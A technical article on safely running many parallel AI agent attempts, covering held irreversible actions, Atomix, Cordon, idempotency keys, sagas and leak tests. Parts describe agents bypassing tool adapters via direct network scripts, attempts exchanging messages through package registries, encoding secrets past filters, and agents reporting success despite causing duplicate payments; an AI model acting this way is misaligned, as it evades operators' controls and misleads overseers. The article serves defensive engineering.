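Some programs save their state periodically so that they can return to it after a crash. Going back undoes the program's own work, but it doesn't put banknotes back into a cash machine or take ink off a page. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls this the output commit problem. Before a system sends any output, it must ensure that no later failure can erase the state that produced it. In best-of-n, the operator intends to discard most states, so under this rule an attempt's output has to wait until the selector has chosen that attempt.

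The survey applies a similar rule to input. The outside world may not repeat a message, so the system saves each one before the program uses it. Agent operators should do the same with real replies, such as a booking reference, because later attempts may need them. The delay from holding output can be as short as a write to disk in crash recovery, but in best-of-n it usually lasts until the slowest attempt has finished.

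Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, applied the rule to programs that run ahead on a guess. Their system, Speculator, is a modification of the Linux kernel. When a program needs an answer from a distant file server, Speculator saves the program's state, guesses the answer and lets the program continue. If the guess is wrong, it returns the program to the saved state. Until the real answer arrives, Speculator handles the program's actions in three ways:

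- it allows actions whose effects it can undo by restoring the saved state
- it stores output to the screen or network, delivers it if the guess was right and discards it if the guess was wrong
- it blocks anything else, such as a command to restart the computer, until it knows whether the guess was right.

The first version of Nightingale and colleagues' system blocked every request that a program running speculatively made to the operating system. They point out that blocking is always correct but limits how much work the program can do while it waits. They then examined the requests group by group and allowed or stored those that were safe. An operator can introduce held actions the same way, starting with strict rules and relaxing them tool by tool.

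Speculator more than doubled the speed of a widely used network file system on a local network, and made it over 14 times as fast on a connection with a 30-millisecond delay. Nightingale and colleagues expected most guesses to be right because two people rarely change the same file at once, but Speculator still improved speed substantially when many guesses were wrong. Most attempts in best-of-n lose, so the system discards most of what it stores and improves safety more than speed.

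When another program tries to read guessed data, Speculator also either makes it wait or makes it part of the guess, so that it can be rolled back too. Agents' attempts need the same precaution. Otherwise, an expense system might read a draft booking from an attempt's database branch and notify a manager, even though the attempt's own emails are being held.

*Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) describes a simpler method used in business software. Suppose a shop has to record an order and send a confirmation. If it sends the confirmation first, the database may then reject the order. If it records the order first, the program may crash before sending the confirmation. With an outbox, the program writes the order and the message to the database in one transaction, so the database keeps both or neither. A separate program, the relay, then sends the stored messages in sequence.

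If the relay crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it may send the message again. The next section covers this problem. The method also depends on developers putting every message in the outbox, which Richardson warns they may forget to do.

Copying an outbox together with its relay can cause several database branches to email the same customers, as in the accident described earlier. In best-of-n, only the main database should have a relay, and an attempt's messages should reach that database only after the attempt wins.

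### How Atomix releases or discards an attempt's actions

Mohammadi and colleagues describe the outbox as the closest equivalent in production software to the way Atomix holds irreversible actions. Atomix extends the idea from database messages to any tool call that passes through an adapter, a small piece of code between the agent and the tool. The tools themselves need no changes, and an adapter in the prototype takes about 17 lines. Each attempt goes through four steps:

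1. **Record.** When the attempt calls a tool, the adapter notes what the call reads and what it may change, for example one traveller's booking. It also supplies the action's class, which determines whether the call runs at once or waits. Atomix saves a version number for everything the attempt reads.
2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned or stopped, the program that runs the attempts seals the attempt's list of reads and actions. If the attempt then tries to add anything, Atomix rejects the addition and aborts the attempt. No action can slip in after the selector has made its choice.
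3. **Check earlier work.** Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished. It then compares the saved version numbers with the current ones, and aborts the attempt if something it read has since changed.
4. **Commit or abort.** For the winner, Atomix releases the held actions and accepts the completed ones as final. For each loser, it deletes the held actions and reverses the completed ones where it can, starting with the latest.

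The third step relies on all work being numbered. Each resource r has a counter, frontier(r), that reaches a given number only after all lower-numbered work on r has committed or aborted. Let e be the highest number on any of an attempt's reads or actions. The attempt may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r on its list.

Suppose another agent is already changing the traveller's return flight. Its work is numbered 6 and the new trip is numbered 7, so the trip can't commit until the other agent has finished. If that agent has changed the booking the trip was based on, the version numbers no longer match, and Atomix retries the trip from the new state.

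In simulated tests, four agents acted on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. With the version check, Atomix allowed no contradictory changes in 100 runs, compared with about five per run without it. Locking the whole workflow also prevented contradictions, but made agents wait for each other even when they were working on different orders. With 64 agents and a single lock, the average wait was 2.4 seconds per task. Atomix keeps a separate frontier for each resource, so agents working on different orders did not have to wait.

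In best-of-n, each attempt is a separate transaction. The program running the attempts commits the winner and aborts the others, but it advances the frontier only after every loser has finished aborting. A loser that hangs can therefore delay the winner until the operator's time limit stops the hung attempt.

Discarding the losers before the winner commits also risks leaving the operator with no plan to run, because the winner may still fail its version check. It is safer to save each loser's list of requests until the winner has committed, so that the selector can return to the second-best plan.

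Atomix doesn't check whether a plan makes sense, but operators can add their own check that runs just before the commit. In 22 trials with invalid plans, Atomix committed all 22 without such a check and none with it. Atomix's built-in checks also depend on the program that moves the frontiers to move them at the right time. When the researchers deliberately moved a frontier too early, Atomix committed work out of order in all 200 trials.

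### Example – the trip with held actions

The company from the first example now runs its eight attempts through Atomix. It labels the room hold as reversible at a cost, and the fare lock and the email as irreversible. Each attempt then receives the following replies:

| Action | Reply to the attempt | If the attempt wins | If the attempt loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | Real results | Nothing to release | Nothing to undo |
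| Hold a room | A real booking reference | The hold stays | Atomix cancels the hold |
| Lock a fare for 5 dollars | "Queued" | Atomix sends the request and the airline charges the fee | Atomix deletes the request |
| Email the traveller | "Queued" | Atomix sends the email | Atomix deletes the email |

The company now pays one fee and sends one email instead of eight of each. It still places eight holds and cancels seven of them, and if the hotel has only five rooms left, the attempts compete for those rooms. Labeling the hold as irreversible would delay it too, but the room might be gone by the time the selector chooses a plan.

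The adapter should reply "queued", which is accurate and indicates that no reference number exists yet. If it replied "sent" or "paid", the agent would plan its next steps around something that hadn't happened, and a selector reading the record might count the fare as secured. If the traveller's email should include the fare lock's reference number, the agent can leave a placeholder for the system to fill in after the airline replies.

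Atomix releases held actions in the order the attempt requested them, so the agent should request the fare lock before the email that announces it. The next section covers what happens if the airline refuses the fare lock, and a later one gives the rates at which Atomix and other methods let unwanted actions through.

### Checking the whole task before release

Even a winning attempt can include calls that are reasonable individually but harmful in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may disclose the key. A filter that checks only the message can miss this if the agent has reworded or encoded the text.

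The Cordon system holds a task's file changes in shadow state, a private version of the files like the copies described earlier, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Each outbox entry contains the destination, the content, the approval it needs and a link to the earlier results it came from. Cordon records these links while the agent works, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

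When the agent has finished, Cordon checks all the files and messages together against the user's wishes, the agent's permissions and the company's policy as they stand at that moment. If the traveller has cancelled the trip since the agent started, for example, the check should reject a plan that was correct earlier. Cordon then either moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages, or discards both. When policy requires a person to approve an action, the approval covers only that action, to one destination, for a limited time.

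#### What the test showed

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks to test this. They combined nine kinds of existing defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. They adapted each defence and tried the adapted version on the five tasks in its category.

| System | Stopped before the harmful effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
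|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one task, a routine helper command added text to a file that controls remote logins. The request looked harmless, but Cordon ran the command in the shadow copy, found the changed file and stopped the task. In another task, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

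The figure of 14 out of 45 combines the results of nine defences, each tested on five tasks. It isn't the score of any commercial product, and a company that uses several defences together might do better. The tasks also favour Cordon, because the researchers designed them around risks that show up only in the task as a whole. The result is good evidence that checking the whole task can catch such risks, but it doesn't show how common they are. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

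For best-of-n, a more important gap is that Cordon's test involved no competing attempts. If eight attempts each have an acceptable email waiting, all eight pass Cordon's check, and a system that releases everything acceptable will send them all. The selector still has to decide which attempt may commit, and Cordon is then useful as a final check on that attempt.

Holding the effects did little harm to the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On selected tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of cases with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference the researchers attribute to normal variation. It completed all the selected command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench with or without Cordon.

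Cordon also undid file changes more completely than common git commands. In tests of failed steps, two of these commands left a median of 73 differences. A more thorough git clean-up removed the leftover files but did not restore changed file permissions, so three of 15 resumed tasks failed. With Cordon, all 15 resumed correctly.

When somebody approved every risky task, the average running time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The delay would be far longer if the approver were in a meeting, because held actions have to wait for that person.

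### When an attempt needs the real reply

The main objection to holding actions is that an attempt can't explore steps that depend on a real reply. The agent receives only a "queued" status, not the airline's or hotel's response. If it is negotiating a group rate by email, its second message depends on the hotel's answer to the first, and running more attempts in parallel won't produce that answer.

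How much holding an action disrupts an attempt depends on the task. A confirmation email at the end of a booking needs no reply, so holding it doesn't affect the attempt. If a reply is needed but easy to predict, the attempt can continue on a stated assumption, as described in the previous section. The attempt has to stop when the next steps depend on what the reply says, as in a negotiation.

The operator can then split the task at these points:

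1. Several attempts search in parallel. They read, work in private copies and queue any action whose reply they don't need.
2. Each attempt stops at the first irreversible action whose real reply it needs, and hands over the exact request with a plan for the remaining steps.
3. The selector chooses one attempt.
4. The system releases that attempt's held actions, performs the chosen action once and saves the reply.
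5. The system takes a new snapshot that includes the reply, and a new set of attempts starts from there.

In the negotiation, eight attempts would each draft the first email, and the company would send one of the drafts. After the hotel replied, eight more attempts would draft the next email. The hotel would see a single conversation, even though 16 attempts had worked on it.

Atomix can work this way because the operator decides how much of a task one transaction covers. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that each transaction cover one phase of an agent's work, which is more than a single call but less than an entire workflow. Each stage of a split task can be one of these phases.

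*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) presents a data analysis agent that works in cycles. The agent first explores the data without changing anything, then carries out a step and checks the result. If the result passes, the agent keeps it and moves on. Otherwise, the agent discards the step, including its traces in the agent's memory, and retries up to twice.

On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With a stronger model, the gap was smaller (77.4% against 74.2%). In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps were allowed to affect later ones, which suggests that starting clean after each failure helps. Sun and colleagues tested retries one after another, without any payments or messages to outsiders. Their results support working in checked stages, but they don't show that the method is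 safe on live services.

#### What splitting costs

Splitting a task adds delay, because each stage lasts as long as its slowest attempt. If attempts in each stage take between two and ten minutes, two stages take about 20 minutes, although an attempt that was slow in the first half and fast in the second would have needed only 12. Waiting for the outside reply adds to this delay. Atomix itself adds almost none, taking less than half a millisecond to commit one of eight attempts in tests. The agent built by Sun and colleagues needed about 23 coding steps per task, compared with nine for Claude Code, but used fewer tokens with one of the two models.

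The larger drawback is lost exploration, since everything after the first action builds on a single choice. Suppose flight A costs 200 dollars and flight B costs 220, but flight A arrives so late that the only suitable hotel costs 300 dollars. With flight B, the traveller can stay at a hotel that costs 240. The trip then costs 500 dollars with flight A and 460 with flight B. A selector that compares only fares will choose flight A, and no later attempt can correct this once the company has paid.

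To avoid this, attempts can assume a reply and plan past the stopping point, and the selector can compare the complete provisional plans. After the real reply arrives, the new attempts revise the rest. Where the irreversible action is cheap and harmless, the operator can also let more than one attempt take it. Locking both fares would cost 10 dollars and let the search continue from each. This is reasonable for a fee the company pays itself, but not for an email, because the recipient would again receive messages from plans the company later drops.

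Splitting a task into stages and choosing a winner after each one can also improve the result. Suppose a task has five stages and an attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of getting each one right. An attempt at the whole task has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − (31/32)^8, or about 22%. If the system instead chooses among eight attempts after each stage, it needs only one good attempt per stage, and the chance of success rises to (1 − (1/2)^8)^5, or about 98%.

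The second figure assumes a selector that always identifies a good half-finished plan. If it chooses correctly only nine times in ten, the chance of getting through all five stages falls to about 58%. Half-finished work is often harder to judge than finished work because the selector's tests may run only at the end. Splitting is therefore most useful where each stage produces something the selector can check. The operator should also move irreversible actions towards the end of the task where possible, so that fewer stops are needed.

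### Actions that bypass the adapter

An adapter can hold only the calls that pass through it. If an agent has a shell and an open network, it can write a short script that contacts the airline directly, and Atomix will not detect or hold the request. An agent may also bypass the adapter without trying to evade it, for example when its test suite calls a live service or when it uses a website because the booking tool returned an error. Mohammadi and colleagues state that such calls are outside the system's control.

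Cordon closes part of this gap by running commands in a sandbox with no network access by default. If a tool needs the network, its traffic goes through a local program that permits only listed hosts. Cordon also compares the files before and after each command, so it catches a script's undeclared changes to the workspace. It either rejects tools whose effects it can't observe or records their use as a violation. For parallel attempts, the operator should choose rejection, because a record helps only with cleanup after the action.

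A list of permitted hosts allows attempts to write to those hosts as well as read from them. A package registry, for example, may accept uploads at the same address that serves downloads, and attempts have used such services to exchange messages. It is safer to give the attempts no direct network access and run the search tools outside their sandboxes. The attempts can then reach the sites only through the adapter, which passes them search results.

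The operator should also give the live passwords and keys only to the program that releases held actions. An attempt that tries to contact the airline directly will then fail to sign in. This doesn't protect services that need no login, such as a public contact form, so the network block is still needed.

Wrong labels have much the same effect as a bypass. If an adapter describes an email tool as reversible, Atomix runs every call immediately. If it names too few of the resources a call affects, Atomix may miss a conflict. Naming too many only makes some attempts wait unnecessarily, so the broader description is safer when an operator is unsure.

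### Offers that expire while actions wait

An airline may raise a fare, or another customer may take the last hotel room, before the selector has finished. Atomix's version numbers don't reveal this, because they change only when another transaction commits through Atomix. The operator needs the system to recheck price and availability with the airline or hotel just before it releases the winning booking, ideally before it aborts the losing attempts.

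Each held request should include the terms on which the selector chose it. If a plan won because of a $412 fare, the request can state that amount as a limit. If the fare has since risen, the system should return to the selector, because another attempt may now have the better plan.

The operator can also set a deadline for the selector. Suppose a quote is valid for 30 minutes, seven attempts finish within 12 minutes and the eighth needs 45. The company would probably lose the quoted fare by waiting for the eighth, so the selector should choose from the seven. The deadline must also leave time for any approval, because the quote will have expired if a manager answers after 40 minutes.

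Refundable holds are the best protection against expiry, and Atomix lets each attempt place them immediately. To avoid eight holds at one hotel, the company can place a single hold before the search begins and give its reference to all eight attempts. This works when the likely choice is known in advance, such as the hotel next to a conference. If the attempts must find the hotel themselves, the company has to either take several rooms off the market temporarily or risk losing the chosen one.

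## Releasing the winner's actions and undoing the losers'

After the selector picks a winner, the system sends the winner's held actions and reverses anything the losing attempts did outside their own copies, such as placing refundable hotel holds. Both jobs consist of requests to services the operator doesn't control, and any of these requests can fail or go unanswered.

A careful release has four steps:

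1. **Check.** Confirm that the facts behind the winning plan are still true.
2. **Order.** Arrange the actions so that an early refusal does the least damage.
3. **Send.** Make sure that each action happens once, even if a reply goes missing.
4. **Record.** Save the outcome of each action before starting the next.

### Checking that the plan still holds

The winning attempt may have read the traveller's profile 40 minutes before the release. Atomix compares version numbers and aborts the winner if anything the winner read has changed. This is safe but can be wasteful. If somebody adds a phone number to the profile, the profile's version changes and the winner fails the check, although the phone number has nothing to do with the plan.

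The alternative is to check only the conditions the plan depends on, such as whether the trip is still approved and its dates are unchanged. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. Before each write reached a PostgreSQL database, another program could change the data, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the write unsafe.

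| Check at the time of writing | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| The record's version | 80% | 0% |
| The conditions for the action | 0% | 0% |

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the 80% does not predict results on other systems. The condition check works only for conditions someone has listed. It let through every unsafe write in five other cases that the list did not cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The version check stopped three of the five. The other two involved changes in separate tables, which left the record's version unchanged.

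For a few costly actions, the version check is the better choice because a needless stop only sends the plan back to the selector. Atomix users can reduce needless stops by having the adapter name a smaller resource, such as the trip's dates instead of the whole profile. But naming resources too narrowly can cause violations. When Mohammadi and colleagues did this deliberately, Atomix committed 66 violations in 200 trials.

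The system should record the data's version number when it serves the data to the agent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, relying on the version number the model wrote in its request led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Some models wrote a wrong number, which sometimes matched the changed record. There were no unsafe writes when the system used the number it had recorded.

A check also becomes less reliable if time passes before the write. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the write, a separate check was no better than none. The gap was so short that at most 0.2% of checked writes were unsafe when changes arrived at random times. For fares, putting a price limit in the held request, as suggested earlier, removes this gap. A small risk remains where a service doesn't accept such a condition.

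Blocked agents often try again. The small models in these tests did so in 48.2% of cases when the notice included only the fact that the version had changed, but in 1.6% when it included the failed condition and the current value. A clear notice reduces retries, but the system still has to block any that occur.

### Putting the actions in order

Sending all the winner's actions at once is fast, but the traveller's email may go out before the airline has refused the fare lock. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by waiting for each call to finish before issuing the next.

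The email announcing the fare lock has to come after the lock itself. Where the operator can choose the order, the action that would cost least if the rest of the plan failed should go first. Suppose the trip needs the 5-dollar fare lock and a non-refundable 300-dollar conference ticket, and each seller independently refuses one request in ten. Whichever goes first, there is a 9% chance that it succeeds and the second fails. The average loss per trip is 45 cents if the fare lock goes first and 27 dollars if the ticket does.

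If the airline refuses the fare lock, the system should stop before sending the email and return to the selector. It should keep the winner's hotel hold for now, because the runner-up may use the same hotel. The runner-up's own hold may already be gone, since Atomix finishes undoing all the losers before it releases the winner. An operator who wants a second room in reserve therefore has to hold it outside the attempts.

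### Sending each action once

A payment request can time out even though the service has made the payment, because the reply was lost. After a timeout, the company risks paying twice if the system resends the request and not paying at all if it doesn't.

An idempotency key solves this problem if the service supports one. The key is an identifier the system sends with a request. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeats with the original result.

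Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how current models handle such failures. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing and email, in 25,930 runs. The six strongest models, with an instruction to do everything exactly once, caused duplicates at very different rates:

- **The service acted, but its reply was lost:** 0.5% of runs. The models looked up whether the action had happened before trying again.
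- **The request was delayed and took effect later:** 56%. The lookup found nothing, the model sent a second request, and both went through.
- **The network delivered one request twice:** 74%. The model saw no error, so it had no reason to check.

Better reasoning can't fix the second case. Suppose one request has been lost and another will take effect in an hour. Until then, every lookup gives the same answer for both, so any rule that resends the first will also resend the second. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking led to exactly one action in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When a program attached keys automatically, 94% of runs led to exactly one action, and the average run took a minute and a half.

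Letting the models attach a key to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from runs in which the first request had no key or the model invented a new one for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1" to the old one. Li recommends that the program around the model fix one key for each intended action. In best-of-n, the program that releases held actions can do this. It should save the key before it first sends the request, so that a crash can't erase it.

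Operators should also check the software that carries their requests. Many programs automatically retry after a timeout without reporting the retry to the model. In the tests, these retries reduced the share of runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%.

Keys eventually expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that keeps them for 24 hours by default. If a service with this default charges a card on Friday evening and the reply is lost, a retry on Monday with the same key will charge the card again.

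Where a service accepts no keys, the operator has to decide in advance whether a duplicate or a missed action would be worse. A second copy of a reminder does little harm, so the system can resend it. If a payment request gets no response, the system should leave it to a person, who can ask the seller whether it went through. The agent's final report is not a reliable way to find duplicates, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

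### When only some of the actions go through

A database can make several changes all-or-nothing because it controls all of them. Nobody has that control over both an airline and a conference organiser. If the system buys from one seller first, the other can still refuse. If it sends both requests at the same time, one may succeed and the other fail. Asking both sellers beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because the last ticket may sell in the meantime.

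An all-or-nothing purchase would require each seller to promise, before either sale, to complete its sale when told to. Database engineers call this two-phase commit. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't offer this guarantee, and that no software placed in front of them can add it. Atomix can't add it either. It retries the failed action a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out and which one failed.

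That record should be detailed enough for a person or program to finish the job. For a trip that stopped halfway, it might look like this:

| Action | Outcome | Details to save |
|---|---|---|
| Fare lock | Done | Airline's reference, 5 dollars paid, time the lock ends |
| Airport transfer | Unknown | Idempotency key and its expiry, time sent, where to check |
| Conference ticket | Refused | Seller's reply ("sold out") |
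| Email to the traveller | Not sent | Full text, with the reason for stopping |

The record needs a separate label for actions whose outcome is unknown. If the transfer is marked as failed, someone may book a second car, and if it is marked as done, the traveller may find no car at the airport. The record should also identify the attempt and the approval behind each action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, treats this link between an outside effect and the records that authorised it as part of an agent's accountability.

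The company can't undo the fare lock, so the best remaining plan is usually one that uses it. The selector can search the saved losing plans for another with the same flight.

A simple method may be enough for choosing what to do next. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four controllers on 37 half-finished tasks. At each point, a controller could check a result, wait, retry, continue with another part of the task, undo a step or ask a person. A planner that looked several steps ahead and three simpler controllers each finished 28 of the tasks safely.

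Two language models working from the evidence alone safely finished 9 of 58 tasks, compared with 30 when they also received the planner's recommendations. This result favours putting the recovery rules in a program, although the study didn't test whether advice from simpler rules would have helped the models as much. The controllers also had a list of every possible outcome and delay, which a real operator would rarely have.

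### Idempotency keys across parallel attempts

Engineers designed idempotency keys for a single program that repeats the same request. In best-of-n, a key's effect also depends on whether parallel attempts share it.

Suppose attempts 3 and 5 at booking the same trip both try to lock a fare before the selector has chosen a winner. The system could build the key from the trip and the attempt, such as `trip-418/attempt-3/fare-lock`, or from the trip alone, such as `trip-418/fare-lock`.

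| What happens | Key with the attempt's identity | Key for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 3 repeats its request after a timeout | One lock | One lock |
| Attempts 3 and 5 request the same fare | Two locks | One lock |
| Attempts 3 and 5 request different fares | Two locks | One lock, for whichever request arrived first |

The first kind of key is common. Several Atomix adapters include the branch in the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. If each attempt has its own agent ID, the siblings' keys always differ. The rounded time can also produce different keys within a single attempt. If the system rounds times down to the nearest five minutes, a request at 11:59 and its retry at 12:01 get different keys, and the company pays twice.

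If all attempts at a task share one key, services differ in how they handle attempt 5's different request. According to Li, the payment company Stripe rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. Attempt 5 then gets an error and may lose because of it, even if its plan was better. A service that doesn't compare the details would be worse, because it would return attempt 3's reference to attempt 5. If attempt 5 won, the company would hold a lock on the wrong flight. In both cases, the fare the company locks depends on which attempt sent its request first, when it should depend on the selector's choice.

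A key computed from the request's content avoids that conflict but still allows two locks when the fares differ. It can also merge requests the company means to make twice, such as bookings of identical rooms for two colleagues, unless the key includes the traveller or the booking number.

Idempotency keys can't determine which plan is better, which is another reason to hold irreversible actions until the selector has decided. The program that releases the actions can then use a single key for a given task and step. If the airline refuses the request and the selector moves to another plan, the changed request needs a new key. If the airline didn't answer the first request, the system has to find out whether it succeeded before sending the second, because a new key would let both go through.

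When several attempts each actually need a refundable hold, the key should include the attempt's identity. This avoids the shared bookings that cloned machines can cause.

### Restored agents that rewrite their requests

A key protects against duplicates only if the retry uses the same key. An ordinary program that restarts from a saved state can usually repeat its request exactly, but a language model often writes a slightly different request.

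*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends 500 dollars to Bob. The agent invents a reference number for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then crashes while fetching a receipt, and its software restores it to a point before the payment. It doesn't remember paying, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new request, and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

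The researchers tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. Setting the model to always choose its most likely words doesn't reliably prevent duplicates, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text it generates. The experiment was small and used one model, but the fault doesn't depend on a rare mistake, because the agent was acting consistently with its restored state.

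The same paper reports a related problem with approvals. An agent used a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, it held the approval again and could apply it to another customer. The reuse worked in both trials where the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed whenever the service kept a list of used approvals.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one approval can lead to two payments. The software saves its state after the user approves an invoice, then makes the payment and checks the receipt as one step. It saves again only when that step finishes. If the receipt check fails, the latest saved state still shows the invoice as approved but unpaid, so resuming from it can send a second payment. To prevent this, the operator should log the payment as soon as it is sent, in a place that a restore doesn't overwrite,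 and the payment service should mark the approval as used.

Tree search makes these problems more likely, because the agent deliberately returns to earlier states many times. The proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and dates. There are three possible results:

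- **The call means the same as an earlier one.** ACRFence returns the recorded answer, and nothing goes to the bank.
- **The call differs in substance, for example in the recipient.** ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier call. To continue, the agent has to declare a new branch.
- **The call reuses a spent approval.** ACRFence warns the agent before the call goes out.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues haven't yet built or tested ACRFence. Its weak point is the model's comparison. If the model wrongly classifies two payments as different, the agent can declare a branch and pay twice. If it wrongly classifies them as the same, the second of two genuine invoices for the same amount goes unpaid while the agent treats both as paid.

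Declaring a branch also doesn't undo the first payment. If Bob has his 500 dollars and the new branch pays Carol, the company has paid both. For best-of-n, the system should therefore treat a new branch as a new attempt and hold back its payments. A simpler defence against exact repeats is a key that the releasing program creates and stores outside the agent. If the restored agent changes the amount, a service that compares the details of requests with the same key will reject the new one, which is safer than paying twice.

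### Undoing the losers' actions

In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a way to organise compensation, which means offsetting earlier actions with later ones. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) summarises it, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo it. If a step fails, the system runs the undo operations for the steps already completed.

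The system undoes a losing attempt's steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose an attempt reserves a conference place and then adds a dinner to it. If the system cancels the place first, the organiser may refuse, or may cancel the place and still charge for the dinner. Zhu and colleagues don't allow their controller to undo a step while anything that depends on it exists or may still take effect.

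A person should write each undo operation in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a language model writes the undo steps while planning the work. *Robust Agent Compensation* warns that the model may pick the wrong operation or supply the wrong details, such as another attempt's booking reference. An adapter can instead save each attempt's booking reference when the hotel returns it and pass it to a fixed cancellation call.

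Even a successful cancellation can cost money. If the hotel charges 10 dollars per cancellation, a trip with seven losing holds costs an extra 70 dollars. Similarly, Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice for a while.

A hold is also visible to outsiders until the system cancels it, and many hotels email a confirmation as soon as they accept a booking. If the agents enter the traveller's email address, the traveller could get eight confirmations and seven cancellations, even though the system has held back the agents' own emails. The agents can avoid this by giving the company's address until the selector has chosen a winner.

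Compensation is also a poor general remedy for failed calls. In one test on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of an agent's tool calls go wrong. Atomix finished 57% of tasks with no leftover side effects, compared with 7% for a version using saga-style compensation. A version that restored checkpoints and replayed the work finished 53%, but replay can repeat an email or a payment. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, and the researchers built the competing versions themselves.

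#### Try, confirm, cancel

Some services support a safer arrangement called try-confirm-cancel. The "try" request reserves something for a limited time, "confirm" makes the reservation final, and "cancel" releases it. An unconfirmed reservation expires automatically, much like a temporary hotel hold.

In best-of-n, all eight attempts could reserve a room, and the system would confirm one. It would still cancel the other seven to free the rooms sooner, but if a cancellation failed, the room would be held only until the deadline. The arrangement also makes partial releases less likely. If the hotel, the airline and the conference have all accepted a reservation, the system can retry each confirmation until it succeeds, as long as it finishes before the first reservation expires.

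The method works only if the service offers the "try" step, and many services don't. An email, for example, can't be sent tentatively without the recipient seeing it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, setting up the method also took about 50 lines of code per tool, roughly three times as many as an Atomix adapter.

#### Example – seven cancellations

Each of the company's eight attempts has placed a hotel hold that doesn't expire by itself. The selector picks a winner, and the system cancels the other seven holds. Suppose each cancellation independently fails 5% of the time.

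If each cancellation has a 5% chance of failing, all seven succeed with a probability of 0.95^7, or about 70%. In the other 30% of trips, at least one unwanted booking survives. A company that arranges 1,000 trips a month would have about 350 unwanted bookings across about 300 trips, so someone would have clean-up work every day.

Retrying a failed cancellation helps if the failures are brief and unrelated. If one retry also fails 5% of the time, the chance that an unwanted booking remains falls to about 1.7% per trip. Repeating a cancellation is usually safe, because a hotel can't cancel the same booking reference twice.

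Failures with a shared cause happen together. If the hotel's cancellation system is down 5% of the time, 95% of trips leave no extra bookings, but the other 5% leave all seven. An immediate retry will then fail too, so the system running the agents has to keep the booking references and try again later until the cancellations succeed.

A booking can also appear after the clean-up. If a losing attempt's hold request timed out, the hotel may still process it a few minutes later, and the system has no booking reference with which to cancel it. Some time after the release, the system should list the company's bookings with the hotel and cancel any that don't belong to the winner.

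## Measuring what still leaks and choosing how many attempts to run

If an operator finds a stray booking on the hotel's list during live use, another guest may already have lost the room. A test can find many leaks like this before the system touches a real service. The results also help the operator decide how many attempts to run, since each extra attempt can also leak.

### A test for leaks

The test runs the whole system, including the selector and the program that releases held actions, against stand-ins for the outside services. It has five parts:

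1. **Record outside calls.** A recording sink is a program that accepts emails, payments and web requests, stores them and passes nothing on. The operator should send all of the sandboxes' network traffic to it, so that it also catches scripts that bypass the adapters. The sink has to return realistic replies, because an attempt that stops at an error has fewer chances to leak.
2. **Make attempts lose.** The selector should reject some attempts, but attempts also end in other ways. The test should make a tool fail, let an attempt run out of time, change data that an attempt has read, and have the final check refuse a plan.
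3. **Vary the number of attempts.** The operator runs the same tasks with n at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and counts the messages, bookings, files, database rows and running programs that remain. A lone attempt that wins has no losing siblings, so any residue at n = 1 has another cause.
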